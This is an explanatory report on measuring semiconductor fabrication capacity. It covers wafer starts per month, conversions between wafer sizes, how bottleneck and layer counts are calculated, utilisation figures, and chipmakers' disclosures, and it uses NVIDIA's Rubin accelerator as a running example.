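# Measuring semiconductor fabrication capacity across integrated and disaggregated supply chains

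## Wafers, fabs and the companies that make a chip

Semiconductor fabrication capacity is the amount of chipmaking that a factory, company or country could do in a given period, usually measured in wafers per month. A wafer is a thin disc, normally of silicon, on which a chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of a chip at once. Governments look at capacity figures when they plan subsidies, and analysts use them to judge how many AI chips the world can make.

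After a wafer leaves the fab, someone still has to cut it up, find the chips that work and package them. An AI chip also needs memory, which comes from a different fab. In some supply chains one company does nearly all of this, while in others the work passes between four or more companies, each of which publishes figures only for its own part, if any.

### One accelerator from design to test

In *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Mexico*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has begun to collect chip statistics, divides chip production into three steps: design, wafer fabrication (the "front end"), and assembly, testing and packaging (the "back end"). The Rubin GPU, a recent product of the American chip designer NVIDIA, goes through all three. It is an AI accelerator, a packaged chip built for training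 and running AI models.

Engineers first decide what the chip must do, then plan its circuits with specialised software and check the result on a test bench. Design takes little machinery, but the OECD estimates that it accounts for about half of the value added across the whole chain. The number of designs has almost nothing to do with production volume. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for NVIDIA and many others, made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report for that year. Each product might have filled anywhere from a few wafers to many thousands.

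A fab takes a blank wafer through a cycle of polishing, coating, printing a pattern with light (lithography), etching and implanting ions, and repeats the cycle for each layer of the chip. At this stage one can count wafers going in, wafers coming out, or dies, the individual chips on the wafer. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (2026) describes two processor dies in each Rubin package, both as large as lithography allows. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives the area of each die as around 800 square millimetres.

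That is enough to estimate how many fit on a wafer 300 millimetres across. The wafer's area is about 70,700 square millimetres, or 88 dies' worth, but rectangles do not fill a circle. A common approximation, with d for the wafer's diameter and S for the area of a die, subtracts the loss at the edge:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S) ≈ 88 − 24 ≈ 64

So one wafer can supply the processor dies for 32 accelerators if every die works. The package also contains other logic, including separate small dies, or chiplets, for input and output, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

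The memory comes from another kind of fab. Rubin uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. A memory maker processes its own wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, then cuts them into dies and stacks them. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, a teardown of an accelerator system from the generation before Rubin, describes a 36-gigabyte stack from the American memory maker Micron, with 12 DRAM dies on top of a logic "base die". The newer stack that Micron (2026) began shipping in volume for Rubin systems early in 2026 has the same number of layers and capacity. SemiAnalysis counts eight stacks per Rubin, for a total of 288 gigabytes, which matches the maximum that NVIDIA advertises.

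Two processor dies therefore need 96 DRAM dies and eight base dies. Memory output can be counted in DRAM wafers, DRAM dies or finished stacks. Dividing the number of DRAM dies by twelve can overstate the number of finished stacks, because a bad die or a bad joint can spoil a stack whose other dies all work.

Packaging joins the parts into a single unit, called the package. NVIDIA uses CoWoS, a TSMC technology that connects processor dies and HBM stacks on a shared wiring layer, called the interposer. TSMC's packaging lines handle many interposers together on each wafer and separate them afterwards. Interposers are large, and one version that TSMC has had in production since 2024 covers three and a half times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

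Technicians test dies while they are still on the wafer, then test the completed package. A package that passes is a usable accelerator. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then do the final assembly and testing of NVIDIA's products.

### Who does which step

NVIDIA is a fabless company, meaning that it designs and sells chips but owns no fab. In its February 2026 annual report, NVIDIA says that it relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, with wafers from foundries such as TSMC and Samsung and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A ranking of companies by wafer capacity would put NVIDIA at zero, but it secures capacity at other companies by placing non-cancellable orders, paying deposits, and sometimes paying a premium.

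TSMC is the standard example of a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It sells no chips under its own name, which it presents as a promise never to compete with its customers.

In the older arrangement, one company, called an integrated device manufacturer (IDM), designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. SK Hynix of South Korea is an example. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape* (2025), only IDMs make commodity memory, because competition in that market depends heavily on scale. Any designer with money and a suitable design can try to buy capacity at a foundry, whereas an IDM's fab serves the IDM's own products. This matters when reading capacity figures, because a country could have a great deal of wafer capacity and still have none that a fabless company could use.

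The last of the four is the outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), which packages and tests chips for others. One example, from Kotasthane (2024) in *Chips, Nodes and Wafers*, is CG Semi in Sanand, India. Micron also has a back-end plant in Sanand, but Micron is an IDM. Neither site appears in the OECD's fab statistics, which cover only the front end. The OECD started with the front end because wafer fabrication accounts for nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending, compared with 10 to 15% for assembly, testing and packaging.

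Real companies do not fit these categories very well. Samsung runs memory fabs in Korea and China as an IDM and also makes chips under contract in Korea and the United States. The OECD calls such a company an "IDM-foundry" and puts Intel in the same group. NVIDIA buys memory from one side of Samsung's business and wafers from the other, and a single capacity figure for Samsung would mix the two. TSMC does packaging as well as fabrication, and it has broadened the meaning of "foundry". Its "Foundry 2.0" market includes packaging, testing, mask-making and every IDM outside memory, and TSMC puts its own share of that market at 40% for 2025. This share is not comparable with one based on the older meaning of "foundry", because the two describe different markets.

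### What "wafer starts per month" means

The formal unit of capacity is wafer starts per month (WSPM), which the OECD defines as the "maximum number of silicon wafers" that a fab can process in one month. According to the OECD, the figure does not depend on the type of chip, the size of the die or the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

Under this definition, wafer starts per month (WSPM) is a fab's installed capacity, the number of wafers its equipment could process in a month. The name can mislead because "starts" sounds like a count of wafers the fab actually began processing. Utilisation is the ratio of actual activity, measured by either starts or shipments, to installed capacity.

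An invented fab shows how far apart the ceiling and the useful output can be. Suppose it makes nothing but 800-square-millimetre processor dies on 300mm wafers, at a steady pace:

| In one month | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 10,000 wafers | what the equipment could process |
| Wafer starts | 9,000 wafers | 90% utilisation |
| Completed wafers | 8,750 wafers | 250 scrapped along the way |
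| Dies on those wafers | 560,000 | 64 per wafer |
| Good dies | 392,000 | 70% die yield |

At two dies each, that is enough for 196,000 accelerators. Multiplying the installed capacity of 10,000 wafer starts per month (WSPM) by 64 dies per wafer and dividing by two would have given 320,000. The 196,000 accelerators would still need about 1.57 million HBM stacks before sale. If the same fab switched to chips of 100 square millimetres, each wafer would hold around 640 of them, ten times as many, but the fab's capacity would still be 10,000 WSPM.

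The steady pace is a simplification. Wafers spend weeks or months in the line, so the ones a fab finishes in March are not the ones it started that month. An expanding fab will therefore start more wafers than it completes, even if it scraps none.

TSMC reports a 2025 capacity of more than 17 million 300mm-equivalent wafers. Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists shipments of 15.0 million that year. Shipments were therefore at most about 88% of capacity. This is an average over all of TSMC's fabs, old and new, so it is not a reliable estimate for the lines that make AI chips.

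### Converting between wafer sizes

Fabs use wafers of several diameters, mainly 150, 200 and 300mm (6, 8 and 12 inches). To add them up, statisticians convert them by area, most often into 200mm equivalents. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so one 300mm wafer counts as

(300/200)² = 2.25

wafers of 200mm. A memory fab that can start 150,000 wafers of 300mm a month becomes a fab of 337,500 WSPM in 200mm equivalents. The OECD does this conversion for several planned fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, with capacities of 150,000 to 200,000 WSPM, and gives 330,000 to 450,000 after rounding.

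Leaving out the wafer size can make a capacity comparison very misleading. The average advanced logic fab in the OECD's data has a capacity of 72,000 WSPM in 200mm equivalents. A memory fab with a capacity of 150,000 WSPM in actual 300mm wafers is nearly five times as large when both are converted to a common unit, but it looks only about twice as large if the wafer sizes are left out.

Press releases set the same trap. SEMI (2022), the trade association for suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, forecast that fabs working with 300mm wafers would reach 9.2 million "wafers per month" in 2025. Just over a year later, SEMI (2024) projected that world capacity would pass 30 million "wafers per month" in 2024. Read side by side, the two figures suggest that 300mm fabs make up less than a third of the total. If the world figure is in 200mm equivalents, as such totals usually are, the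 9.2 million becomes 20.7 million and the share is more like two-thirds. (The years differ by one and both numbers are forecasts, so this is only approximate.)

TSMC instead reports everything in 300mm equivalents. Its 17 million wafers a year equal about 1.4 million a month, or 3.2 million a month in the OECD's unit.

The conversion equates wafers only by silicon area. Large dies waste a larger share of a small wafer at the edge. By the approximation above, a 200mm wafer would hold about 23 dies of Rubin's size, so for these dies a 300mm wafer is worth more than two and a half 200mm wafers rather than 2.25. More importantly, advanced logic and memory fabs today all use 300mm wafers, according to the OECD. In the statistics, 2.25 wafers at an old 200mm fab that makes power chips equal one wafer at a 3nm fab, even though the older fab cannot produce accelerators.

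### One unit for three kinds of line

People measure the capacity of logic fabs, memory fabs and packaging lines in wafers per month, so two figures can measure different things even when the wafers are the same size. The investor site Rallies' *TSMC Tops $100B Revenue with 36% Growth, Margins Hit 62.3% in Q4*, for example, gives CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, although these wafers carry interposers and finished dies from elsewhere. The OECD warns that comparisons of wafer fabrication alone are becoming "increasingly inadequate" as foundries combine fabrication with packaging. One Rubin accelerator takes up two places on a logic wafer, 96 places on DRAM wafers and one on a packaging wafer, so 100,000 wafers per month would correspond to a different number of accelerators for each type of wafer.

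## How engineers calculate a fab's capacity

Engineers have to calculate a fab's installed capacity rather than read it off a machine, because each machine does only one kind of step and a wafer returns to the same kind of machine many times. They call each visit a pass. A chip with 40 mask layers (patterned layers) needs at least 40 passes through lithography.

For each group of similar machines, planners work out how many passes the group can do in a month, then divide by the passes that one wafer needs:

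wafer starts per month = machines × wafers per hour × hours in the month × uptime ÷ passes per wafer

Uptime is the share of time that machines can run, after subtracting time lost to maintenance and breakdowns. The group of machines with the lowest capacity is the bottleneck, and it sets the capacity of the whole fab because every wafer has to go through it.

Suppose that the bottleneck is a group of ten lithography machines, each of which prints 150 wafers an hour. In a month of 720 hours, at 85% uptime, they can do

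10 × 150 × 720 × 0.85 = 918,000 passes

At 40 passes per wafer, the fab can start 22,950 wafers a month. If the owner switches to a chip that needs 60 passes, the limit drops to 15,300. The headline capacity falls by a third, even though the fab has the same machines and they print as many layers a month as before.

Lithography is a common bottleneck because companies try not to buy more lithography machines than they need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which prints with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the price of one recent model at roughly $180 million. Lithography machines are also the most sensitive to a change of products, according to Page (2001), a master's thesis on planning for uncertain demand.

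The number of wafers per hour can change too. Tom's Hardware gives 160 for an EUV model from around 2021 and 195 for its successor, which an upgrade can raise to 230. A fab with the newer model as its bottleneck could therefore gain 18% in capacity without adding a machine. Chipmakers do buy such upgrades. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the company's finance chief reports €3.3 billion of quarterly revenue from machines already in the field, €400 million more than ASML had forecast, mainly because of upgrades. (Rated speeds assume a particular dose of light, so a layer that needs more light takes longer.)

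### Capacity depends on the products

Most fabs make several products at once, and each product uses the machines in different proportions. *Illusion of Capacity* (Fordyce, Milne and colleagues, 2012), a tutorial by planners from IBM and elsewhere, works through an invented fab with three product families, called Antelope, Gazelle and Lion. The table lists the passes that each group of machines can do in one period and the passes that one wafer of each product needs. For each product, the last row gives the lowest result from dividing the passes available in each group by the passes needed per wafer.

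| Machine group | Passes available | Antelope | Gazelle | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-ultraviolet lithography | 100 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Deep-ultraviolet lithography | 100 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Ion implantation | 150 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Metal etching | 130 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Special machines for Antelope and Gazelle | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Special machines for Gazelle | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Most wafers if the fab makes only this product** | | **15** | **12.5** | **10** |

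Each product has a different bottleneck: the special machines for Antelope, mid-ultraviolet lithography for Gazelle and deep-ultraviolet lithography for Lion. A mix can therefore yield more wafers than any one product alone. The fab can make 14 wafers of Antelope, two of Gazelle and two of Lion, a total of 18, without exceeding any limit. Its maximum number of wafers ranges from 10 to 18 depending on the product mix, so a planner has to choose a mix before calculating the maximum.

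The table also assumes that any machine in a group can do any of the group's work, which Fordyce and colleagues say is rarely true. In one of their variations, three of the five mid-ultraviolet machines can do only certain operations and the other two can do only the rest. A Gazelle wafer needs four passes on each set. The two machines can do 40 passes between them, so the limit for Gazelle falls from 12.5 wafers to 10.

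According to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*, leading fabs try out a photomask (the plate that carries the pattern for a layer) on several EUV machines and may then use it on only the one that gives the best yield. A calculation that treats all EUV machines in a building as interchangeable will therefore tend to overestimate capacity.

Planners inside a company know about these restrictions, and some keep a set of limits. In an example from Fordyce and colleagues, the fab can start 1,000 wafers in total, but no more than 600 with one type of wiring, 500 with another, and 100 with a particular optional feature. Someone outside the company would normally see only the total. Fordyce and colleagues also describe a "cultural preference" in the industry for stating capacity as wafer starts, even where that measure fits badly.

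### Theoretical and practical capacity

Machines also spend time on work that does not move a product wafer forward. *An Integration of Static and Dynamic Capacity Planning for a Ramping Fab* (Seidel, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains how the German chipmaker Infineon plans capacity at a fab in Kulim, Malaysia. The planners begin with the time each product should need on each machine, leaving out breakdowns, quality checks, test production and rework (steps repeated because something went wrong). They then allow for uptime and set aside some hours in which a working machine should stand idle, so that queues do not build up.

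For the fab with ten lithography machines, the allowances could look like this (the percentages are only illustrative):

| Assumption | Passes per month | Starts at 40 passes per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine runs every hour | 1,080,000 | 27,000 |
| Uptime is 85% | 918,000 | 22,950 |
| Machines also stand idle for 10% of all hours | 810,000 | 20,250 |
| Rework and test wafers take 5% of the remaining passes | 769,500 | about 19,200 |

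An engineer could defend any of these as the fab's capacity. The lowest is 29% below the highest, and a definition such as the OECD's "maximum number of silicon wafers" does not specify which to use. The choice also affects utilisation, because a company that subtracts the idle hours from its capacity can report 100% utilisation while its machines stand idle for a tenth of the month.

It may seem wasteful to leave a machine idle when it costs $180 million. But machines break down at random and wafers do not arrive at even intervals, so a machine that is nearly always busy will nearly always have a queue. The queues lengthen the cycle time, which is how long a wafer takes to get through the fab. With u for the share of available time that the bottleneck machine is busy, the example in Fordyce and colleagues uses this curve:

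cycle time ÷ pure processing time = 2 + 0.5 × u/(1 − u)

When a machine is busy 80% of the time, the formula gives a cycle time of 4 times the processing time. This rises to 6.5 times at 90% and 11.5 times at 95%. The 0.5 in the formula measures variation in the fab. If it rises to 0.8, the machine can be busy only 71% of the time before the cycle time exceeds 4 times the processing time. A fab that could make ten Lion wafers if its machines were always busy can therefore make only eight if its owner has promised customers a cycle time of 4 times the processing time and the variation stays at 0.5.

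This makes capacity partly a business decision. If the planned work exceeds the total machine time, the company must buy machines. Seidel and colleagues write that "there is room for discussion" if the work only uses some of the idle hours, since the company might put off the purchase and accept slower deliveries.

The calculation also uses averages. Infineon supplements it with a simulation that follows batches of wafers through the fab, with random breakdowns, over eight weeks or six months. The simulation can reveal wafers piling up at machines that seem to have time to spare. It needs data that outsiders do not have on breakdowns, repair times, batching rules and the wafers already in the line. An outside estimate will therefore usually resemble the simpler calculation, with guesses for several of its terms.

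### Why output comes months after starts

A rule known as Little's law connects the number of wafers in a fab to the speed at which they move through it:

wafers in process = start rate × cycle time

By Little's law, the average number of unfinished wafers in a fab equals the rate at which it starts wafers multiplied by the average time each one takes to finish, called the cycle time. This holds over a long enough period, as long as the fab is not filling up or emptying. If a fab starts 22,950 wafers a month and each takes three months, it will hold about 68,850 unfinished wafers. A new fab begins with none and needs at least one cycle time to fill up before it can finish wafers at the rate it starts them.

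Suppose a new fab starts 2,000 wafers in January and raises its monthly starts by 2,000 each month, with a cycle time of exactly three months and no scrap. In June it starts 12,000 wafers and finishes the 6,000 it started in March. By the end of June it has started 42,000 wafers and finished 12,000, with 30,000 still in the line. The company could truthfully say in a press release that the fab is running at 12,000 wafers a month, although its June output is 6,000.

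A fab that is adding machines can also start fewer wafers than its installed machines could process. Kalir and Rozen, who model fabs during such a build-up, discuss keeping starts below the bottleneck's capacity, for example by delaying them four weeks. This margin helps because cycle times are hard to predict while new machines are arriving. Seidel and colleagues found past cycle times a poor guide in Kulim for the same reason.

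On the curve above, raising a fab's utilization from 80% to 90% yields 12.5% more wafers a month but increases the number of unfinished wafers by 83%. By Little's law, if an owner does this in a shortage, each new order takes considerably longer to arrive.

### Counting layers instead of wafers

Some wafers need more passes than others, so engineers can measure a fab's capacity by the number of layers it prints. The fab with ten lithography machines then has a capacity of 918,000 wafer layers a month, whether its chips need 40 passes or 60. Researchers who compare fabs have counted layers for decades, because counting wafers would favour whichever fab made the simplest chips.

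The Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing programme at the University of California, Berkeley, is an early example. It began in April 1991 with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the cooperation of chipmakers in Asia, Europe and the United States, according to *Benchmarking foreign electronics technologies*. The researchers visited fabs, interviewed staff and used production data to calculate measures such as the number of layers printed per lithography machine per day.

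*Benchmarking semiconductor manufacturing* (Leachman and Hodges, 1996) covered 16 plants. Their equipment, processes and products were very similar, yet important measures of productivity differed by factors of three to five. Estimating a fab's output from a list of its machines is therefore risky, since two fabs with nearly the same list could perform very differently. However, these plants operated in the early 1990s, and today's much more automated 300mm fabs may well differ less.

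Applying the measure to AI chips requires layer counts for the processes that make them. Public figures mostly cover EUV layers, which are only part of the total. Tom's Hardware reports that even in TSMC's 3nm process, most patterning steps use the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

TSMC's 5nm process has up to 14 EUV layers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. For 3nm, Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, give 25 for the original version, N3B, and 19 for N3E, the version they expected most customers to use. TSMC reduced the count partly by printing three critical layers with one EUV exposure each instead of two, which it said would also shorten the cycle time. If each counted layer is one pass through an EUV machine, a fab limited by those machines could start about 32% more wafers of N3E than of N3B, but both would appear in the statistics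 as 3nm capacity.

Less is public about 2nm. Jones (2025) points out in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC's main technical paper on the process omits even the basic dimensions that such papers normally contain. SemiAnalysis noticed that TSMC had found a way to print one of the lowest metal layers with several fewer EUV masks, but the total for the process is unknown.

DRAM, the memory inside HBM, uses fewer EUV layers but is adding them. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that ASML expected DRAM to go from 5 EUV exposures in 2025 to between 7 and 10 in 2030. If EUV were the bottleneck, a memory fab that bought no more EUV machines would start 29% to 50% fewer wafers in 2030 than in 2025. It would not necessarily make less memory, because the newer processes fit more bits on each wafer.

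Counting EUV layers also lets engineers add up wafers of different kinds. Kandek (2026) cites an estimate that one gigawatt of Rubin-class GPUs requires about 55,000 wafers at 3nm, 6,000 at 5nm and 170,000 of DRAM, and about 2 million EUV passes. Multiplying these wafers by the published layer counts of 19, 14 and 5, respectively, gives 1.98 million passes, close to the estimate. DRAM accounts for 74% of the wafers but only 43% of the EUV passes.

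This measure also has weaknesses. Making a 7nm chip with DUV machines alone can take up to 34 patterning steps, against nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. If capacity is measured in passes, the DUV fab appears to do nearly four times as much work for the same chip. Counting finished layers instead makes the two fabs look equal, even though the DUV fab needs much more machine time for each wafer. Neither count includes yield. In some fabs, lithography is not the bottleneck. Modern flash memory, for example, has hundreds of stacked layers that the fab deposits and then etches through together, with few extra masks, so its mask count is a poor guide to the load on the machines.

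Newer lithography machines will change the counts again. Intel found that High-NA machines could do in one exposure what took three on an ordinary EUV machine, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. But each High-NA exposure covers only half the area, according to Bits&Chips' *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U*. A processor die as large as Rubin's would need two exposures joined together, which slows the current High-NA model from 175 wafers an hour to 135. One pass at that speed still takes only about half the machine time of three passes on an ordinary one at 195 wafers an hour. TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, so most AI processors are unlikely to be made with it before then.

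### Products made from two wafers

Some chips are made from two wafers. Flash memory makers such as Kioxia of Japan and YMTC of China build the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bond the wafers face to face and cut the pair into chips. Sony and other image sensor makers similarly bond a wafer of light-sensitive pixels to a wafer of processing circuits.

A fab that can process 20,000 wafers a month and bonds them in pairs has a capacity of 20,000 if one counts wafers entering the line and 10,000 if one counts finished pairs. Both counts are reasonable, and a company that switched from ordinary to bonded memory could appear to double its capacity or leave it unchanged, depending on which is used. US subsidy rules avoid the ambiguity for some products by counting "stacked wafers".

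Capacity is harder to count when a sensor's two wafers come from different companies. If a sensor maker buys its circuit wafers from a foundry, each company can correctly report 10,000 wafers a month. A world total would then include 20,000 wafers for 10,000 wafers' worth of sensors.

Bonding whole wafers also lowers yield, because the fab cannot choose which dies to pair and a good die may land on a bad one. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work and the faults are unrelated, 81% of the pairs will work, before any losses from the bonding itself.

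Counting mask layers works better than counting wafers when a product is made by bonding two wafers together. If one wafer has 25 mask layers and the other has 30, the product has 55, whether it is counted as one wafer or two and regardless of who made each wafer. This measure does not include the capacity of the bonding machines, which could be the bottleneck.

Making a processor can also use up a second wafer that has no circuits on it. In Intel's 18A process, the wires that supply power run along the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. To reach the back, the fab bonds the front of the wafer to a blank "carrier" wafer, turns the pair over and removes most of the original wafer's silicon. A count of blank wafers purchased could include both wafers, while a count of wafer starts would normally include only the one with circuits.

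The change also alters the layer count. KitGuru reports that an 18A chip has 11 to 16 metal layers on the front, compared with 12 to 19 in Intel's earlier process, and three new ones on the back. Intel (2026) advertises up to 44% fewer masks, but only for two of the lowest signal layers, and presents the reduction as a way to help offset the cost of the layers on the back. An 18A wafer therefore does not necessarily need fewer passes overall, let alone 44% fewer.

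Early in 2025, Jones expected Samsung to introduce back-side power in 2026 and TSMC in 2026 or 2027. Jones had heard that customers for high-performance chips wanted it but phone-chip customers did not, because of the cost, so a foundry might offer the same process generation with and without it. Switching a production line from phone chips to AI chips would then change the number of passes per wafer and therefore the line's wafer capacity.

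## What chip companies report about their capacity

Company disclosures can give some help to outsiders who have to guess at uptime and machine speeds, but how much depends on what the company sells. A foundry sells manufacturing, so its investors want to know how many wafers it can make and how many it has sold. An integrated manufacturer sells finished chips and seldom publishes wafer counts. A fabless designer has no manufacturing capacity of its own, but its accounts show how much it has promised to pay for other companies' capacity.

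### Foundries

TSMC publishes its shipments every quarter and its capacity once a year, both in 300mm equivalents. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, reports its monthly capacity each quarter, but in 200mm equivalents. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) uses the usual factor of 2.25 to convert 300mm wafers to 200mm equivalents. UMC of Taiwan publishes shipments and a utilisation rate, and dividing shipments by the utilisation rate gives its capacity. GlobalFoundries, based in the United States, publishes shipments.

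The table converts these figures to 300mm wafers a month. The periods differ, so it is only good for rough comparisons.

| Company and measure | Published figure | Arithmetic | 300mm equivalents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC capacity, 2025 | over 17 million 300mm a year | ÷ 12 | over 1,417,000 |
| TSMC shipments, 2025 | 15.02 million 300mm | ÷ 12 | 1,252,000 |
| SMIC capacity, Q2 2026 | 1.097 million 200mm a month | ÷ 2.25 | 488,000 |
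| SMIC shipments, 2025 | 9.7 million 200mm | ÷ 12 ÷ 2.25 | 359,000 |
| UMC capacity, Q3 2025 | about 1.0 million 300mm shipped, 78% utilisation | ÷ 0.78 ÷ 3 | about 427,000 |
| GlobalFoundries shipments, 2024 | about 2.1 million 300mm | ÷ 12 | about 175,000 |

SMIC's capacity figure comes from the industry site AnySilicon, which also gives enough detail to check the conversion from 300mm wafers to 200mm equivalents. SMIC's capacity rose by 19,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, and its managers said they had added about 8,000 wafers a month of 300mm capacity. Multiplying 8,000 by 2.25 gives 18,000, which is consistent with the reported increase after rounding.

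By this count SMIC has about a third of TSMC's capacity. The wafers are very different, though, as one can see from what customers pay. TSMC had revenue of NT$3,809 billion in 2025, or about $122 billion, and VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls, puts advanced packaging at about 8% of it. The rest comes to around $7,500 for each wafer shipped. SMIC took in $2.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and shipped the equivalent of 1.1 million 300mm wafers, or about $2,100 each. (Both companies also sell some other services, so the true wafer prices are a little lower.)

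TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each process. In the last quarter of 2025, 28% came from 3nm, 35% from 5nm and 14% from 7nm. Because a 3nm wafer costs far more than one made on an older process, these three processes made up much less than 77% of the wafers sold. The 3nm share had risen from 23% a quarter earlier, while total wafer shipments fell by 3%. Customers may have bought more 3nm wafers or paid more for each one, and an analyst has to assume a price for each process to tell which.

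SMIC splits its wafer revenue by wafer size rather than by process. In the second quarter of 2026, 78.2% came from 300mm wafers, according to AnySilicon. Many old processes also run on 300mm wafers, so this share is a poor indicator of how many AI chips SMIC could make.

Capacity figures for particular sites also combine old and new processes. TSMC puts the combined capacity of its four largest 300mm sites in Taiwan at over 13 million wafers, about three-quarters of the company's total. These sites run processes ranging from 3nm to 0.13 micrometres, the latter dating from the early 2000s.

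TSMC tends to announce growth rates for its newest lines. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that the company expects combined capacity for 2nm and A16, the process after it, to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would make it 2.9 times as large. TSMC did not give a starting figure, so the forecast could mean a rise from 50,000 wafers a month to 145,000 or from 100,000 to 290,000. It also gave no starting figure for the "11x" in the title, its estimate of growth in demand for AI accelerator wafers.

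### Why reported utilisation can exceed 100%

The Chinese foundry Hua Hong reported utilisation of nearly 103% for the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Utilisation above 100% should be impossible if capacity is the most that a fab can process.

*Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (Jewell, 2014) estimated utilisation by dividing the total wafers TSMC and UMC shipped each quarter by their combined capacity, which both companies published quarterly at the time. The ratio was 35% in the first quarter of 2009, during the financial crisis, and over 100% by the second quarter of 2010. It fell below 80% late in 2011 and was above 100% again in the second and third quarters of 2014. Jewell warned that the ratio might not match true utilisation because of differences in definition and timing, but thought it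 a reasonable guide to the trend.

A wafer shipped in one quarter may have entered the fab the quarter before or sat in storage, so shipments divided by capacity can differ from the fab's actual utilization. Suppose a foundry can process 300,000 wafers a quarter. If it finishes 290,000 and also ships 20,000 from stock, dividing shipments by capacity gives 103%, although the fab ran at 97%. When customers stop taking deliveries, the calculation understates utilization, which could partly explain the very low figure in 2009. Jewell also cites the US Federal Reserve's series for chip factories in the United States, which fell only to 64% in that quarter but covers different companies.

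A utilisation figure over 100% usually means that the company's stated capacity was a planning number, which the fab could exceed for a while. The fab with ten lithography machines from the engineering calculation has a capacity of 20,250 wafers a month if its planners leave machines idle for a tenth of the time. In a shortage, they might accept longer queues and start 22,000, for a utilisation of 109%. The product mix can also push utilisation above 100%. If the company rated the fab at 22,950 wafers a month by assuming 40 passes per wafer, and customers then ordered chips needing 36, the same machines could process 25,500.

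Reported utilisation can also be higher than the ratio of shipments to capacity. SMIC reported 95.8% utilisation for the third quarter of 2025. According to *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*, it shipped 2.5 million 200mm-equivalent wafers that quarter and had capacity for 1.02 million a month, or 3.06 million over three months. Shipments were therefore 82% of capacity. SMIC was expanding, but using the previous quarter's lower capacity raises the result only to 84%.

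The full-year figures have a similar gap. KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins* gives a utilisation of 93.5% and shipments of 9.7 million wafers. Monthly capacity grew from about 0.95 million to 1.06 million wafers over the year, which adds up to around 12 million. Shipments were therefore about 80% of capacity. When calculating utilisation, SMIC may count wafers that it has processed but not shipped, or leave out new machines until they are ready for production.

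SMIC's 93.5% is not directly comparable with the 88% obtained by dividing TSMC's shipments by its capacity. When SMIC's shipments are divided by its capacity, its fabs look less busy than TSMC's. TSMC offers no utilization figure of its own. In the *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, management said a "higher capacity utilization rate" had helped raise profit margins in 2025, but did not give the rate.

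### Integrated makers

When TSMC sells a finished wafer to NVIDIA, TSMC records revenue and a shipment, and NVIDIA records a cost. The sale also appears in TSMC's list of large customers, which shows that one unnamed buyer accounted for NT$727 billion (about $23 billion) of revenue in 2025, more than twice that buyer's 2024 total. An outsider can check whether the two companies' accounts are consistent.

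SK Hynix cuts, stacks and tests the dies from its DRAM wafers itself, so its first sale is of memory, counted in bits or units rather than wafers. The company has commercial reasons not to disclose how many wafers it used, because the number would help competitors work out its costs and yields.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron instead tell investors how fast their output of bits is growing. This is useful for anyone who buys memory, but it combines the number of wafers with the number of bits on each. If a company ships 20% more bits and a new process fits 15% more on every wafer, its wafer output has grown by only 4%:

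1.20 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.04

The reported bit growth would have been the same if the whole increase had come from extra wafers. Bit growth also depends on the product mix. HBM takes up more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM, so a company that moves production to HBM could run its fabs at full capacity and still report slow bit growth.

Integrated makers also announce capital spending and new cleanroom space, the filtered halls where fabs process wafers. Cleanroom space limits how many machines a company can install, so it helps analysts judge how far a site could grow, but a new hall may stand partly empty for years. Capital spending covers buildings, machines, packaging lines and replacements for old equipment. The $40.9 billion TSMC spent in 2025 covered the same mix, but analysts can later compare that spending with the wafers TSMC ships. They cannot do this for SK Hynix, which does not publish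 a wafer count.

Samsung publishes a utilisation rate for its memory lines in its Korean business reports, and the rate is normally 100%. However, the rate is based on hours, so a line that runs day and night all year counts as fully used even if it processes fewer wafers than it could.

Intel has gone further than the others in separating manufacturing from the rest of the company. Since the start of 2024 it has reported its factories as a separate business, Intel Foundry, which charges Intel's product divisions for making their chips. Restated on this basis, the factories had revenue of $18.9 billion and an operating loss of $7.0 billion in 2023. Less than $1 billion of the revenue came from outside customers.

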